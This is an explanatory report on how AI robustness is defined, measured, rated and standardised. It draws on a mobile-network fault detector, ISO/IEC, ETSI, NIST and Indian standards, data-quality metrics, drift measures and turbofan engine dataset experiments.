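# Rating the Robustness of AI Systems: Definitions, Measures, Standards and Consultation

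## What a robustness rating is and who writes the rules

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is robust if its behaviour stays acceptable when its inputs or operating conditions change. A robustness rating is a grade, level or number that summarises several measurements of robustness. It is mainly for people who did not build the system and cannot repeat every test, such as a company choosing between two products or a regulator deciding whether a product may be sold. Standards organisations, regulators and government engineers have proposed ways to produce these measurements and grades. Their proposals differ on what to measure, who should measure it and whether measurement is mandatory.

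### A fault detector in a mobile network

Mobile network equipment keeps counts of dropped calls, failed connections, traffic volume and much else, far more than engineers can watch by eye. Operators therefore use AI to pick out readings that may point to a fault. *Scalable Context-Aware Graph Attention for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Large-Scale Mobile Networks* (Malacarne, Hoel-Høiseth et al., 2026) describes a detector that a national operator runs on its packet core, the part of the network that sets up data sessions and connects phones to the internet. The detector takes in 205 counters every five minutes.

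The detector is built around a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers that a computer fits to examples. The network reconstructs a recent stretch of readings and forecasts the readings that should follow. Other software measures how far both lie from the real readings and alerts engineers when the gap for a counter exceeds a limit. The limits come from the network's errors on a separate stretch of data. The detector works without a list of past faults, because such lists take a lot of work to compile and engineers disagree about what belongs on them. It therefore finds unusual readings, and someone still has to decide whether anything is broken.

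In one case, the detector found a rise in rejected requests caused by visiting foreign phones whose service settings the core could not update, and engineers corrected the configuration before customers complained. But a detector like this can also fail, and it helps to sort the failures by the stage where they start: data, model, human-in-the-loop, integration or deployment.

The data stage concerns the records engineers use to build the detector. Suárez-Varela and Lutu (2025), in *Uncovering Issues in the Radio Access Network by Looking at the Neighbors*, built a similar system at the Spanish operator Telefónica with records from 7,890 cells in one European metropolitan area. A cell is the area that one antenna covers on one frequency band. They left out about 17% of the cells because more than half the readings from each were missing. That was sensible, but if most of the excluded cells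 had been at the edge of the city, the remaining data would have over-represented the centre, and the detector would have modelled normal suburban traffic poorly.

A single corrupted input can cause an error at the model stage. If a collection server stalls and a counter arrives empty, software that fills the gap with a zero makes a busy cell look dead. Malacarne and colleagues write a zero but also give the network a marker showing that the value is missing. Suárez-Varela and Lutu instead repeat the last available reading, which keeps the gap from looking like a fault but could also hide a real fault that began when the data stopped.

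Human-in-the-loop means that a person reviews, approves or can override the system's outputs. The detector in the packet core once raised a cluster of alerts about rejected requests when nothing was wrong. Engineers traced the alerts to a change they had planned to reduce load from a partner company's server. An engineer who trusted the alerts could have reversed a good change and brought the old problem back. Human oversight of this kind may become rarer. *Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, 2026) reports that operators are pushing to deploy networks run by AI agents, while the most advanced models expose new security risks.

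Integration means connecting the model to the equipment and software around it. Suppose a supplier's upgrade changes a counter from failures per minute to failures per five minutes. The neural network has not changed, but every reading is now about five times too large. Real platform changes can alter readings in less obvious ways. When the operator in Malacarne and colleagues' study moved to a new platform, someone had configured it with a shorter maximum call length than the old one, and more calls hit the maximum. The detector correctly raised an alert. The engineers also asked for alerts to go directly into their ticketing system, which would be convenient but would add another connection that can break.

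Deployment covers the system's life after launch. Subscribers change their habits, the operator adds equipment, and counters settle into new ranges. Alert limits that suited last year's traffic may then trigger alarms when traffic is normal. Malacarne and colleagues found that configuration changes and growing traffic regularly caused such alarms in the live network, so operators must keep deciding which persistent alarms reflect a new normal and when to retrain the model.

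### Models, data and kinds of change

In this field, a "model" is the part of an AI system that turns inputs into outputs, using a procedure fitted to data or written by hand. In the example, it is the neural network. A 2025 draft amendment to the international vocabulary standard for AI, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), defines an AI model as a "model used in an AI system". The definition is thin, but it makes clear that the model is one part of the system. The system in the example also includes the software that gathers the counters, the alert limits and the screen on which alerts appear. A laboratory test of the neural network alone would miss the changed counter and the engineer's mistake.

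Training data are the examples used to set the model's adjustable numbers. Test data are examples that the developers keep out of training and use to check the model. The choice of test data determines which weaknesses a test can expose. Suárez-Varela and Lutu split their cells by region, so they tested on parts of the city absent from training. For the operator's own data, Malacarne and colleagues kept back the last fifth of each record, so they tested on a later period. A detector could pass either of these tests and fail the other.

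A perturbation is an accidental or deliberate change to an input or an operating condition. The empty counter is an accidental one. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose to make a model err. *AI Regulation in Telecommunications* (2025) describes research showing that small, carefully chosen input changes can cause wrong predictions in models used for beam selection, which help choose the direction of a radio signal in mobile networks. Good test results against random noise give little assurance against an attack, because an attacker looks for a model's weak points and random errors do not.

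Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use. It can occur even when each individual input is sound. Suárez-Varela and Lutu examined a football match at a stadium that holds more than 80,000 people, in an area outside the training data. Traffic surged, but their detector raised no alarm in any of the 204 surrounding cells. It estimates each cell's expected behaviour from nearby cells, and the crowd had loaded those too. This was the right outcome, since a crowd is not an equipment fault. But the design probably has a drawback, because a fault that hit all the neighbouring cells in the same way might look like a crowd.

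Drift is distribution shift that develops over time after deployment. ITU's *Methods and metrics for monitoring machine learning/artificial intelligence in future networks* (2026), a recommendation from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, names two causes of declining accuracy, data drift and concept drift. In data drift the inputs change, as when evening traffic doubles. In concept drift the right answer for a given input changes. For example, a high count of rejected requests was a reason to investigate before the planned change in the packet core, but afterwards it showed that the new setting was working. Either kind of drift can lower accuracy without any error in the software. Operators therefore need to monitor the incoming data as well as the predictions, and *ITU adopts standard for monitoring AI systems in telecom networks*, from the civil-society project CADE, lists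 both among the kinds of monitoring in the recommendation.

### Measurements, thresholds, ratings and certificates

People often run these four words together, and a good deal of confusion about robustness follows from it.

A measurement is the result of one test, such as the share of a month's alerts that pointed to something worth attention. An assessor judges whether that share is good enough by comparing it with a threshold, or acceptance criterion, which is the result the system must reach. (This is separate from the alert limit inside the detector, which applies to single readings.) Engineers told Malacarne and colleagues that they could accept a detector whose alerts were right 60 to 70% of the time, provided that the false ones were easy to inspect. An operator whose software shut down equipment automatically at every alert would presumably want a much higher share of correct alerts.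 The same measurement could pass in one control room and fail in another, because the acceptance criterion depends on the consequences of a mistake.

A developer who has a measurement and a criterion can make a robustness claim, which states that a named system keeps a specified behaviour, to a specified standard, under specified conditions. An example is "The Telefónica detector raises no false alarm in the cells around a stadium during a football match." This claim is narrow, and anyone with the data can check it.

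A rating gives up some of that precision to provide a summary. It combines several measurements, perhaps from several stages, into one grade, so a reader can't tell from the grade alone which tests went badly. The designers of a rating choose how much to combine. For example, a working group at the IEEE, the international engineers' association, has designed a method that gives an AI system seven separate scores for trustworthiness. One score covers both technical robustness and safety, while others cover accountability and privacy. The group presents its method as a technical basis for rating services and certification programmes.

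A certificate is a document in which an assessor confirms that a product has met a named standard. It may carry a grade or simply record a pass, and its worth depends on what the standard covers. In India, for example, all telecom equipment must be tested and certified under a procedure dating from December 2017, according to the Department of Telecommunications' *Notice for seeking stakeholder inputs*. But *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) points out that the regime concentrates on electromagnetic interference, safety and conventional telecom security, and recommends that India add robustness and fairness. Until that happens, a fault detector could run on fully certified equipment even if no independent person had ever tested the detector's model.

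### Laws, standards and guidance

A law binds the people it covers, and a public authority can enforce it. A technical standard is a document, usually written by a committee of experts, that sets out requirements or test methods in enough detail that different people can apply them the same way. Companies can generally choose whether to follow it, unless a law or contract requires them to. Guidance gives advice on how to do something well. One example is the *Robustness guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, which has chapters on resistance to errors, backup plans and systems that continue to learn after launch. These categories sometimes overlap. The ITU's monitoring recommendation is as detailed as a standard but, according to CADE, has the status of guidance.

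Laws tend to leave out practical detail. A statute may require an AI system to be robust without specifying which tests would show it, so two assessors can reach different verdicts on the same product. Agarwal, of India's Department of Telecommunications, and Nene, of the country's Defence Institute of Advanced Technology, address this gap in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They divide the work into five layers, with different groups responsible for them. Governments and international organisations make the laws. Standards organisations write the standards and the procedures for assessing compliance. Universities, researchers and industry supply the tools and metrics, and developers and auditors handle certification. The roles are less clearly separated in practice, but the division makes it easier to see what is missing. For example, a country may have a law and a standard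 on robustness but no agreed test.

Documents can also move from one category to another. In December 2025 the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) released a standard on the cyber security of AI that builds partly on a British code of practice. The British government plans to update the code to match the standard, according to the trade association techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026). Standards can also become part of the law. India's government does this through notices in its official gazette under the Telecommunications Act 2023, and a notice from the Telecommunication Engineering Centre (2026) of 17 April lists a standard format for databases of AI incidents in telecoms. A 2025 draft of the rules behind these notices would have required operators to comply with the listed standards before deploying or selling equipment,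 according to *New telecommunications standards and certification regime* on the legal news site Mondaq. It is fairly clear what such a duty means for a radio, but less clear what it means for a database format.

### The bodies that write the standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a worldwide federation of national standards bodies. A joint subcommittee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical and electronic technology, prepares their standards on AI. The subcommittee's work includes the shared vocabulary and a series on the robustness of neural networks, the third part of which is in draft. Members of the public normally comment on a text through their national body.

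Europe has three standards bodies of its own. CEN covers most fields, CENELEC covers electrical technology, and ETSI covers telecommunications. CEN and CENELEC run a joint AI committee, which can write new standards or adopt international ones. The AI vocabulary, published in Slovenia as SIST's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2026), is an adopted international standard. ISO and IEC published the text in 2022, and CEN approved it without modification in June 2023. That approval required standards organisations in 34 countries, including several outside the European Union, to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. ETSI also involves national bodies, several of which reviewed and approved its AI security standard, according to *ETSI issues standard for AI model security* from the trade news outlet TelecomTV.

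The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a United States government agency. Its best-known document in this area is the AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, which is voluntary. NIST cannot fine a company whose system is fragile, and its influence depends on how many companies, customers and other authorities adopt its methods.

India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), the technical arm of the Department of Telecommunications, drafts standards and collects comments on them. It also helps run the mandatory certification of equipment, so it is closer to enforcement than NIST is. In 2023 it issued a standard for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems. In November 2024 it issued a draft of a voluntary standard on rating robustness. The draft covers AI used in telecom networks and digital infrastructure, a description that fits a fault detector in a mobile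 network. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, asked its members for their views on the draft on 25 November.

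## What robustness means, and how it differs from accuracy, resilience and security

Someone has to decide what "robust" means before an assessor can rate the fault detector. There are several similar official definitions, but testers who followed different ones would do noticeably different work.

### The official wordings

The most common wording describes robustness as an AI system's ability to maintain its "level of performance under any circumstances". It comes from the international AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024) found it in the vocabulary's 2021 draft and in other standards, as they report in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*. A more recent ISO/IEC draft on statistical testing, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), repeats it.

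ISO/IEC 25059, *Quality model for AI systems* (2023), lists qualities that a buyer or developer can require of an AI system. It places robustness under reliability and defines robustness as the "degree" to which a system is able to "maintain its level of functional correctness under any circumstances".

The American wording is looser. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework, defines robustness as a system's "ability" to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". It takes this definition from ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (ISO/IEC TS 5723, 2022).

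Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy ..." and to perform consistently in these respects, as summarized in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026). High-risk systems include those that judge creditworthiness or university applications.

Some of these texts are under revision. The AI vocabulary and the trustworthiness vocabulary are both in their first editions. SIST reissued the AI vocabulary in 2026 with corrections from December 2025, and ISO/IEC (2022) lists two amendments to it in development. Voting on the draft second edition of the quality model, CEN's *Quality models for AI systems* (2025), closed in March 2026. The draft adds environmental sustainability and a model for AI services but does not change the definition of robustness. NIST is revising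 its framework, so the American wording could change.

### What the wordings ask of a tester

The quality model uses "degree" where both vocabularies use "ability". Wang and colleagues interpret this change as requiring a measurable level of robustness. A tester can report an ability with a yes or a no, but reporting a degree requires a number or at least a scale, which a rating also needs.

The definitions also differ on what the system has to maintain. The AI vocabulary, in the text that SIST adopted, defines performance only as a "measurable result", so a tester could pick almost any measurement. According to the software-quality site arc42, software engineers usually use "performance" to mean speed and efficiency, while AI researchers use it to mean how well a system does its task. If the fault detector took twice as long to produce the same alerts, its performance would have fallen in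 the engineer's sense but not in the researcher's.

A 2022 draft of the quality model still used the term "level of performance". The published standard replaced it with "functional correctness", which means correct results "with the needed degree of precision". That is clearer, but a tester now has to know what the correct results are. This is awkward for the detector in the packet core, which works without a list of past faults. Engineers would have to judge its alerts one by one, or plant artificial faults in old records and see whether it finds them.

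All three definitions contain the phrase "maintain its level", which makes robustness relative. A tester has to measure the system under ordinary conditions and again under altered ones, then compare the results.

The definitions differ most in the circumstances they cover. No finite set of tests can show that a system maintains its performance under literally "any" circumstances, and a single failure would refute the claim. Every system also fails under some circumstances; a detector, for example, needs power. "A variety of" circumstances is too lenient, because a tester could satisfy it with three or four mild conditions, and a supplier would be tempted to choose those. Levene, Adel and colleagues (2024) prefer a "wide range of conditions" in *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems*, but this is no more precise.

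NIST's explanation gives the tester somewhat less freedom. It extends robustness to uses that nobody anticipated at the start, and says that a system in an unexpected setting should minimize potential harm to people. A tester following it would need to measure harm as well as performance. A later NIST report on evaluating AI applications adds that the variety of circumstances should include real-world contexts and what users expect in them.

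An older definition avoids the problem by naming its conditions. SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)*, part of an online guide to systems engineering, reproduces it from a 2010 standard. A robust system functions correctly despite "invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". The quality model has its own list, which includes unseen, biased, adversarial and invalid inputs and external interference. But the word "including" introduces this list, so a tester can start with these conditions but can't tell which others to cover.

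ISO/IEC's draft on neural networks is the most practical of these texts. It repeats the phrase "any circumstances", but then requires an organisation to document the system's intended domain of use and the unusual conditions under test. Robustness under "any circumstances" can probably be tested only against a written list like this. Under Article 15, a tester would also have to decide what level is "appropriate", and consistent performance seems to require more than one round of tests.

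### A claim that someone can test

A robustness claim closes these gaps if it has the form "system S keeps behaviour B within tolerance T under conditions C". S identifies the system and its version, B is the behaviour to measure, T is the acceptance criterion, and C describes the changes that the system must withstand, including their size and duration. Owotogbe and colleagues use much the same four parts in their study of audits.

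Here is a claim for the detector in the packet core, with invented limits on the missing data:

- **S:** the detector as installed in March, with its gap-filling software and alert limits
- **B:** the share of its alerts that engineers judge worth attention
- **T:** at least 60%, the bottom of the range that the operator's engineers said they could accept
- **C:** up to 10 of the 205 counters arrive empty for up to 15 minutes

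A tester could take a month of recorded readings and, at many random moments, blank out ten counters for three readings in a row. The tester would then replay the altered record through the detector and ask engineers to judge the alerts.

A robustness claim needs all four parts. Without S, one tester might examine the neural network alone and another the whole installation. They could easily reach opposite results, because software outside the network fills the gaps and marks the missing values. Without B, the claim might read "the detector stays within 5% when ten counters are empty", and nobody could tell whether the 5% refers to alerts, forecasting errors or processing time. Without C, the claim would again cover "any circumstances".

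The threshold, T, is perhaps the easiest part to forget. The ATIS telecom glossary's entry for *system robustness* describes a system that continues to function despite faults in its components, though its performance "may be diminished" until someone corrects them. The entry doesn't limit how far performance may fall, so a detector that found one fault in ten would arguably still be functioning. The ISO/IEC draft requires testers to set the threshold before the assessment, which prevents a supplier from seeing the result and then choosing a threshold just below it.

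A tolerance can limit how far the result falls or set a minimum for the result itself. Let m₀ be the result under ordinary conditions and m(c) the result under an altered condition c. A limit on the drop requires

m₀ − m(c) ≤ d for every c in C,

while a floor requires

m(c) ≥ f for every c in C.

Suppose 95% of detector A's alerts are right under ordinary conditions and 85% are right when counters are missing. For detector B, the figures are 70% and 68%. If the largest permitted drop is 5 percentage points, B passes and A fails, but the results are reversed if the test instead requires at least 80% of alerts to be right. The ISO/IEC draft uses the drop for one of its main methods, while Owotogbe and colleagues use a minimum accuracy in their example of an image classifier. A limit on the drop helps show what a disturbance does, but on its own it would favour B, whose alerts are less often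 right in both situations.

The words "for every c" also matter, because a detector could average 80% across ten conditions and still fall to 20% in one of them. If that condition is a stalled collection server, which might happen every month, the engineers on duty could not rely on the average.

The conditions also need a boundary. The ISO/IEC draft separates robustness inside the intended domain from robustness outside it. Its example is a speech recogniser built for the German spoken in Germany, where background noise is inside the domain and Austrian German is outside it. Testing the recogniser with Austrian speakers would warn buyers what to expect, without implying that it was designed for those speakers. For a fault detector trained on data from one city, a football crowd is presumably inside the domain and another operator's network is outside it.

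A change in the proportions of inputs can also matter, even when every input is familiar. The overall results of a recogniser designed for equal numbers of men and women may change if 80% of its actual speakers are men. The draft treats that as a robustness concern.

### Robustness and its neighbours

ISO/IEC's trustworthiness vocabulary lists robustness, accuracy, reliability, resilience, security and safety as separate characteristics. They overlap, but a system can be robust while lacking any one of the others, or have any one of the others without being robust.

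**Accuracy** is the closeness of results to the true values. Detector A is more accurate than detector B in both situations, but B loses less accuracy when counters go missing. NIST notes that accuracy and robustness can be in tension. For example, engineers could make a detector less sensitive to any single counter. One corrupted reading would then affect its results less, but it would miss more of the faults that show up in only one counter.

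**Reliability**, as NIST defines it, is the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval" under given conditions. This definition emphasizes performance over time, whereas robustness concerns performance when conditions change. For example, a detector could run for a year without a fault, then send engineers many false alerts when the operator changes its platform. It would be reliable under the conditions it was built for but not robust to the migration. A detector could also handle the migration well but be unreliable because a memory leak makes it crash every week.

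The standards disagree about how robustness and reliability fit together. The quality model makes robustness a part of reliability, and the draft second edition puts it beside availability, fault tolerance and recoverability. Wang and colleagues point out that the 2021 draft of the AI vocabulary and an earlier ISO/IEC report instead make reliability and resilience parts of robustness. If a rating scheme took its reliability score from one document and its robustness score from another, the same test could count twice. It is therefore safer to compare the tests behind two grades than the names of the grades.

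In this report, **resilience** means recovery after failure, in line with NIST's "ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event". If the detector stops whenever the collection server stalls, but restarts within two minutes and works through the backlog, it is resilient but not robust to the stall. It could also be robust to most stalls but poor at recovery, if it kept working through many of them but needed a week of repairs after the first one that stopped it.

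Other definitions of resilience are broader. NIST also calls a system resilient if it can withstand unexpected events, which comes close to robustness. ISO/IEC (2024) defined resilience as the "ability to provide required capability when faced with adversity" in a draft vocabulary, which the Danish Standards Foundation (2026) has since issued in final form. According to a note to the definition, the required capability may change under adversity. During a major outage, for example, an operator might want alerts only about the cells that serve hospitals.

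**Security** covers protection against unauthorised access and use, including theft. If an intruder copies the detector's model but changes nothing, security has failed, but robustness is unaffected because the alerts stay the same. A detector on an isolated network might be very hard to attack and still fail when evening traffic doubles. Security and robustness overlap when an attacker tampers with inputs, and Wang and colleagues observe that researchers often treat them as equivalent in that case. A rating that tested only adversarial examples would therefore leave out much of security and most of the ordinary disturbances that a network encounters.

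**Safety** concerns danger to life, health, property or the environment. A system that switches itself off at the first odd reading may be safe if engineers can do without it for a while, but it is hardly robust. A system that is robust but unsafe is more worrying. Suppose an operator connects the detector to software that shuts down any cell with an alert, and the two do this dependably in all weathers and at every level of traffic. This combination is robust, but it is hazardous if one of those cells carries emergency calls.

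### Four hard cases

The four-part claim still has loopholes, and some odd systems could pass through them.

If one reading in a hundred contains a fault, a detector that always reports "no fault" is right 99% of the time, with or without ten counters missing, so the drop is zero. The detector also has perfect stability, which the ISO/IEC draft defines as "invariant output under specified perturbations on input". It would meet the sample claim above too, because it never raises a false alert. B therefore has to include the mistakes that matter, here missed faults, and T has to include a minimum score under ordinary conditions. For example, testers might plant 50 faults in the record and require the detector to find at least 45 with all its counters and at least 40 with ten missing.

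Changing an input can also change the right answer. Suppose a tester imitates measurement noise by lowering a cell's traffic count step by step to zero. At some point the altered record describes a dead cell rather than a healthy one with noisy measurements, and the detector should raise an alert. A tester who checked only that the output stayed the same would mark this correct alert as a failure.

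C must therefore limit the size of the change, and B must refer to the right answer for the altered input. The ISO/IEC draft allows for this, because testers can specify whether they expect the output to stay the same or change in a certain way. In one of its examples, testers add a positive phrase to a text. A program that judges the text's mood should then become more confident that the mood is positive, or at least not much less confident.

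In concept drift, the reverse case, the readings look the same but the right answer has changed, so a detector that gives the same answer as before is wrong.

A system can also decline to answer. With ten counters empty, the detector might display "not enough data" and pass the readings to an engineer. Under the ISO/IEC draft, handing over control counts as a way to achieve robustness, and the tester then checks how well the system recognises the situations that call for it. But a detector that declined every reading would never make a mistake, so a robustness claim has to specify when and how often the system may decline, and require that someone is there to take over. At one reading every five minutes, the detector takes 288 a day. If it declined 2% of them, engineers would get about six handovers a day, which they could probably manage. At 20% they would get about 58, and might well stop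 checking them.

The last case is a harmful system that resists every disturbance. Suppose someone adapts the detector to pick out people who attend protests, and it keeps finding them after they change their phones or habits. It maintains its functional correctness very well, so under the quality model it is highly robust. NIST's concern for harm is of limited help, because it applies to unexpected settings and this system does its harm in the setting it was built for. Greater robustness makes that harm harder to stop, so someone has to decide that B is acceptable on other grounds, such as law or privacy, before robustness counts in the system's favour.

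A useful system should accept some changes to its operating conditions, such as an engineer ordering the detector to stop shutting down cells. The phrase "any circumstances" makes no exception for such orders. ISO/IEC's quality model covers them under a separate quality, intervenability, which is the degree to which an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm. A robustness claim should also make this exception by leaving authorised commands out of the disturbances to resist in C and including obedience to them in B.

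## Robustness of the data

Engineers gather and clean training data before they have a model to test, so nobody can check a robustness claim yet. But an assessor can look for defects in the data that tend to cause failures later. ETSI's *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026) has formulas for 18 data quality measures, including most of the checks below.

### What an assessor can check

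ETSI measures coverage as the share of required categories that appear in the data, so a sales dataset with records from 8 of a country's 10 regions scores 80%. For a fault detector in a mobile network, the categories might include suburban cells, public holidays and each type of equipment. Low coverage predicts failure under the missing conditions. But a category counts as present even if it has only one record, so an assessor should also set a minimum number of records for each. The score also depends on someone listing the required categories, so it doesn't reflect any conditions they overlooked.

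Completeness is the share of expected values that are present. In ETSI's example, five records from a pump should each contain five values, but three values are missing, so completeness is 88%. The missing values are in three different records, so discarding every incomplete record would lose 60% of the data. The timing of gaps also matters. If counters tend to go missing when a network is overloaded, the model will learn from few examples of overload and will probably perform worst under those conditions.

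A label is the answer attached to an example, such as "fault" or "no fault". ETSI measures label quality by comparing labels with those of experts. In its example, seven of ten labels on images for self-driving cars pass, two name the wrong kind of vehicle, and one outlines a pedestrian too loosely. A model trained on wrong labels tends to repeat the mistakes. If the test data contain the same mistakes, the test counts the model's wrong answers as correct, and the problem appears only when the model is in use.

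Duplicate records can also make test results misleading. If copies of a record end up in both the training data and the test data, the model can pass by using memorized answers. High duplication therefore predicts that a system will do worse after launch than in testing. The measure is the share of records that repeat another, which depends on what counts as a repeat. In ETSI's sample list of five contacts, 40% are duplicates if only the email address has to match, and 20% if the phone number has to match too.

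The provenance of data is where they came from and what people did to them. ETSI has two nearly identical metrics for it, lineage and traceability. Both measure the share of critical data items whose history is fully documented. Gaps in this documentation predict errors like the one with the counter that changed from failures per minute to failures per five minutes. They also make such errors harder to repair, because engineers can't tell which models were trained on the affected records.

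Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data to make a model misbehave. The detector in the packet core could be vulnerable to slow poisoning because its alert limits depend on past errors. An attacker who controlled a collection server could add erratic readings to the data used to set those limits. The resulting errors would raise the limits, and a later attack might stay below them. Ordinary tests could easily miss this kind of gradual poisoning.

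An assessor usually can't measure poisoning directly, but can score exposure to it. Useful measures are the share of records from sources that outsiders can write to, the number of people who can edit the stored data, and the share of files that still match a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents. A checksum can't detect changes an attacker made to the readings before it was computed. ETSI has no metric for poisoning. Its definition of integrity mentions unauthorised changes, but the formula only averages the scores for completeness, accuracy and consistency, so an attacker who kept every value plausible could leave the integrity score at 100%.

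### ETSI's trials and the ISO/IEC series

ETSI issued its document in May 2026 as a technical report, which imposes no requirements. It recommends developing the report into a formal specification. In *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI*, Markovic (2026) sorts the metrics into four groups: the basic condition of the data, whether people can find and use the data in time, fairness between groups of people, and privacy. Robustness depends mostly on the first two groups.

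ETSI tried every metric except lineage on at least one of two public datasets. One is a file called FD001 from NASA, with 20,631 rows of simulated sensor readings from 100 jet engines that run until they fail. The other holds 32,561 records from the 1994 United States census, which researchers use to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. These are some of the results:

| Data | Metric | Result | What ETSI checked |
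|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | Completeness | 100% | Every value in the file |
| Engines | Accuracy | 100% | 192 readings from one sensor on one engine |
| Engines | Reliability | 0.051% variation | One sensor over the first 50 cycles |
| Engines | Timeliness | 99.4% | 1,000 simulated network delays |
| Engines | Traceability | 75% | The accompanying notes, which leave some units unclear |
| Engines | Integrity | 100% | Average of completeness, accuracy and consistency |
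| Census | Completeness | 99.1% | Every value in the file |
| Census | Uniqueness | 99.93% | Records identical in every column |
| Census | Label quality | 100% | 153 people with capital gains above $50,000 |
| Census | Coverage | 100% | Presence of five racial categories |
| Census | Anonymity | 100% risk of identification | Combinations of age, race, sex and country |

The trials show that people can calculate the metrics on real files, which was their main purpose, but some of the scores mean less than they seem to. ETSI set the limits for its accuracy check from the sensor's own average and spread, so a sensor that always read 50 degrees too high would also have passed. For timeliness, ETSI assumed delays with an average of 50 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 20, and set the limit at 100. Its finding that 0.6% of delays exceeded the limit follows from those assumptions. The label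 check covered 153 people, about half a percent of the census file, and they are the easiest cases because a capital gain above $50,000 determines the correct label.

The trials also exposed problems that a quick look would miss. The census file marks missing values with a question mark, so a program that searched only for empty cells would have reported 100% completeness. Three of the engine sensors have constant readings, which are no use to a model. The unclear units in the engine data are also a hazard. ETSI gives one sensor's valid range as 640 to 645 °C in one place and 640 to 645 degrees Rankine (about 82 to 85 °C) in another.

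Simulated data are an easy test for checks of this kind, and ETSI acknowledges that such data typically get a perfect integrity score. Records from a working network would include times when servers stalled or settings changed.

The main international counterpart is the five-part ISO/IEC 5259 series. Its second part, *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), lists 23 characteristics of data quality. Seven have the same names as ETSI metrics, including accuracy, completeness and timeliness. The list also includes relevance, representativeness, balance, diversity and similarity, which relate more closely to whether the data resemble what the system will encounter. For this purpose, ISO/IEC defines a target population as the one "to which inferences are to be made". ETSI's coverage metric partly overlaps with these characteristics, but it only measures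 whether a category is present, while a representative dataset also needs the categories in roughly the right proportions. ETSI is stronger on label quality and privacy, which it measures separately.

Assessors using either list still need an acceptance criterion, such as a minimum level of completeness. The related ISO standard *Data quality part 220 sensor data quality measurement* explicitly leaves out the values that separate good quality from poor, so assessors have to choose their own.

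### Comparing training data with live data

None of ETSI's formulas compares the distribution of the training data with that of the data a system receives in use. The population stability index, a common tool in credit scoring, does this for one input at a time. An analyst divides the input's range into bins and finds the share of training records, p, and the share of live records, q, in each bin. The index is

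PSI = Σ (p − q) ln(p/q),

where ln is the natural logarithm and the sum runs over all the bins. Matching shares contribute zero. Any difference contributes a positive amount, because p − q and ln(p/q) always have the same sign.

Suppose an operator sorts five-minute readings from its cells by traffic. It compares the training data with a recent sample from the network where the detector will run:

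| Traffic | Training share (p) | Live share (q) | (p − q) ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.102 |
| Moderate | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Heavy | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.139 |
| **Total** | 1.00 | 1.00 | **0.241** |

Analysts usually treat an index below 0.1 as stable, 0.1 to 0.25 as a moderate shift that deserves a closer look, and above 0.25 as a major shift that may require a new model. The example's index of 0.24 is just below the threshold for a major shift. If one more percentage point of the live readings moved from light to heavy traffic, the index would rise to about 0.27 and count as a major shift, though the network would hardly be different.

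The values 0.1 and 0.25 have no special mathematical significance, partly because the index depends on the choice of bins. If the analyst merged light and moderate traffic into one bin, the same data would give 0.20. Merging moderate and heavy traffic instead would give 0.17.

It also depends on the number of records. Two samples from an unchanged network differ a little by chance, and with B bins and samples of n and m records the index then averages roughly

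(B − 1)(1/n + 1/m).

With 10 bins and 100 records in each sample, two samples from the same distribution have an average population stability index of about 0.18, so an analyst would often report a moderate shift where none existed. With 10,000 records in each, the average is about 0.002, and an index of 0.05 would be strong evidence of a real change, even though analysts customarily treat it as stable.

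Finally, the index contains no information about the model, so it can't show how much a shift in the data matters. A small shift in an important input could harm predictions more than a large shift in an input the model barely uses. The cut-offs are useful for deciding when to investigate, and operators can repeat the calculation after launch to watch for drift. But using the cut-offs as acceptance criteria also requires tests of the model itself.

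### Good data and a failing model

Checks on the training data can't show how a model will handle inputs absent from that data, which AESIA treats as a particular concern of robustness. A high data score therefore doesn't show that the system will be robust.

ETSI scored the engine file FD001, for example, at 100% for integrity. All the engines in it fail through compressor wear. NASA's companion file FD003 has the same flight conditions but adds a second fault, fan wear. Researchers use both files to train models that estimate how many cycles, or engine runs, remain before failure. When trained and tested on the same file, the best models have a typical error of about 11 cycles for either file, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (2025).

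The error is far larger when a model is trained on FD001 and tested on FD003. It was 51 cycles in *Deep Domain Adaptation for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2025), which averaged five runs of a neural network. *Remaining Useful Lifetime Prediction via Deep Domain Adaptation* (da Costa, Akçay and colleagues, 2019) also found an error of 51 cycles with a different kind of network, compared with 12 for one trained on FD003 itself. An airline whose engines suffer both kinds of wear could not plan maintenance with such a model, however clean the training data were.

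ETSI left coverage out of its engine trial, and FD001 would have scored only 50% against a list of the two faults, so the data arguably did not pass. This is a good reason to check coverage, but poor coverage does not easily explain the reverse experiment, in which models were trained on FD003 and tested on FD001. FD003 contains the flight conditions and the fault found in FD001, so its coverage of FD001 is complete, yet the models had errors of 61 cycles in the 2025 comparison and 50 in the earlier study. Perhaps the same readings imply a different remaining life depending on which part is wearing out, and the models had learned from a mixture of both faults.

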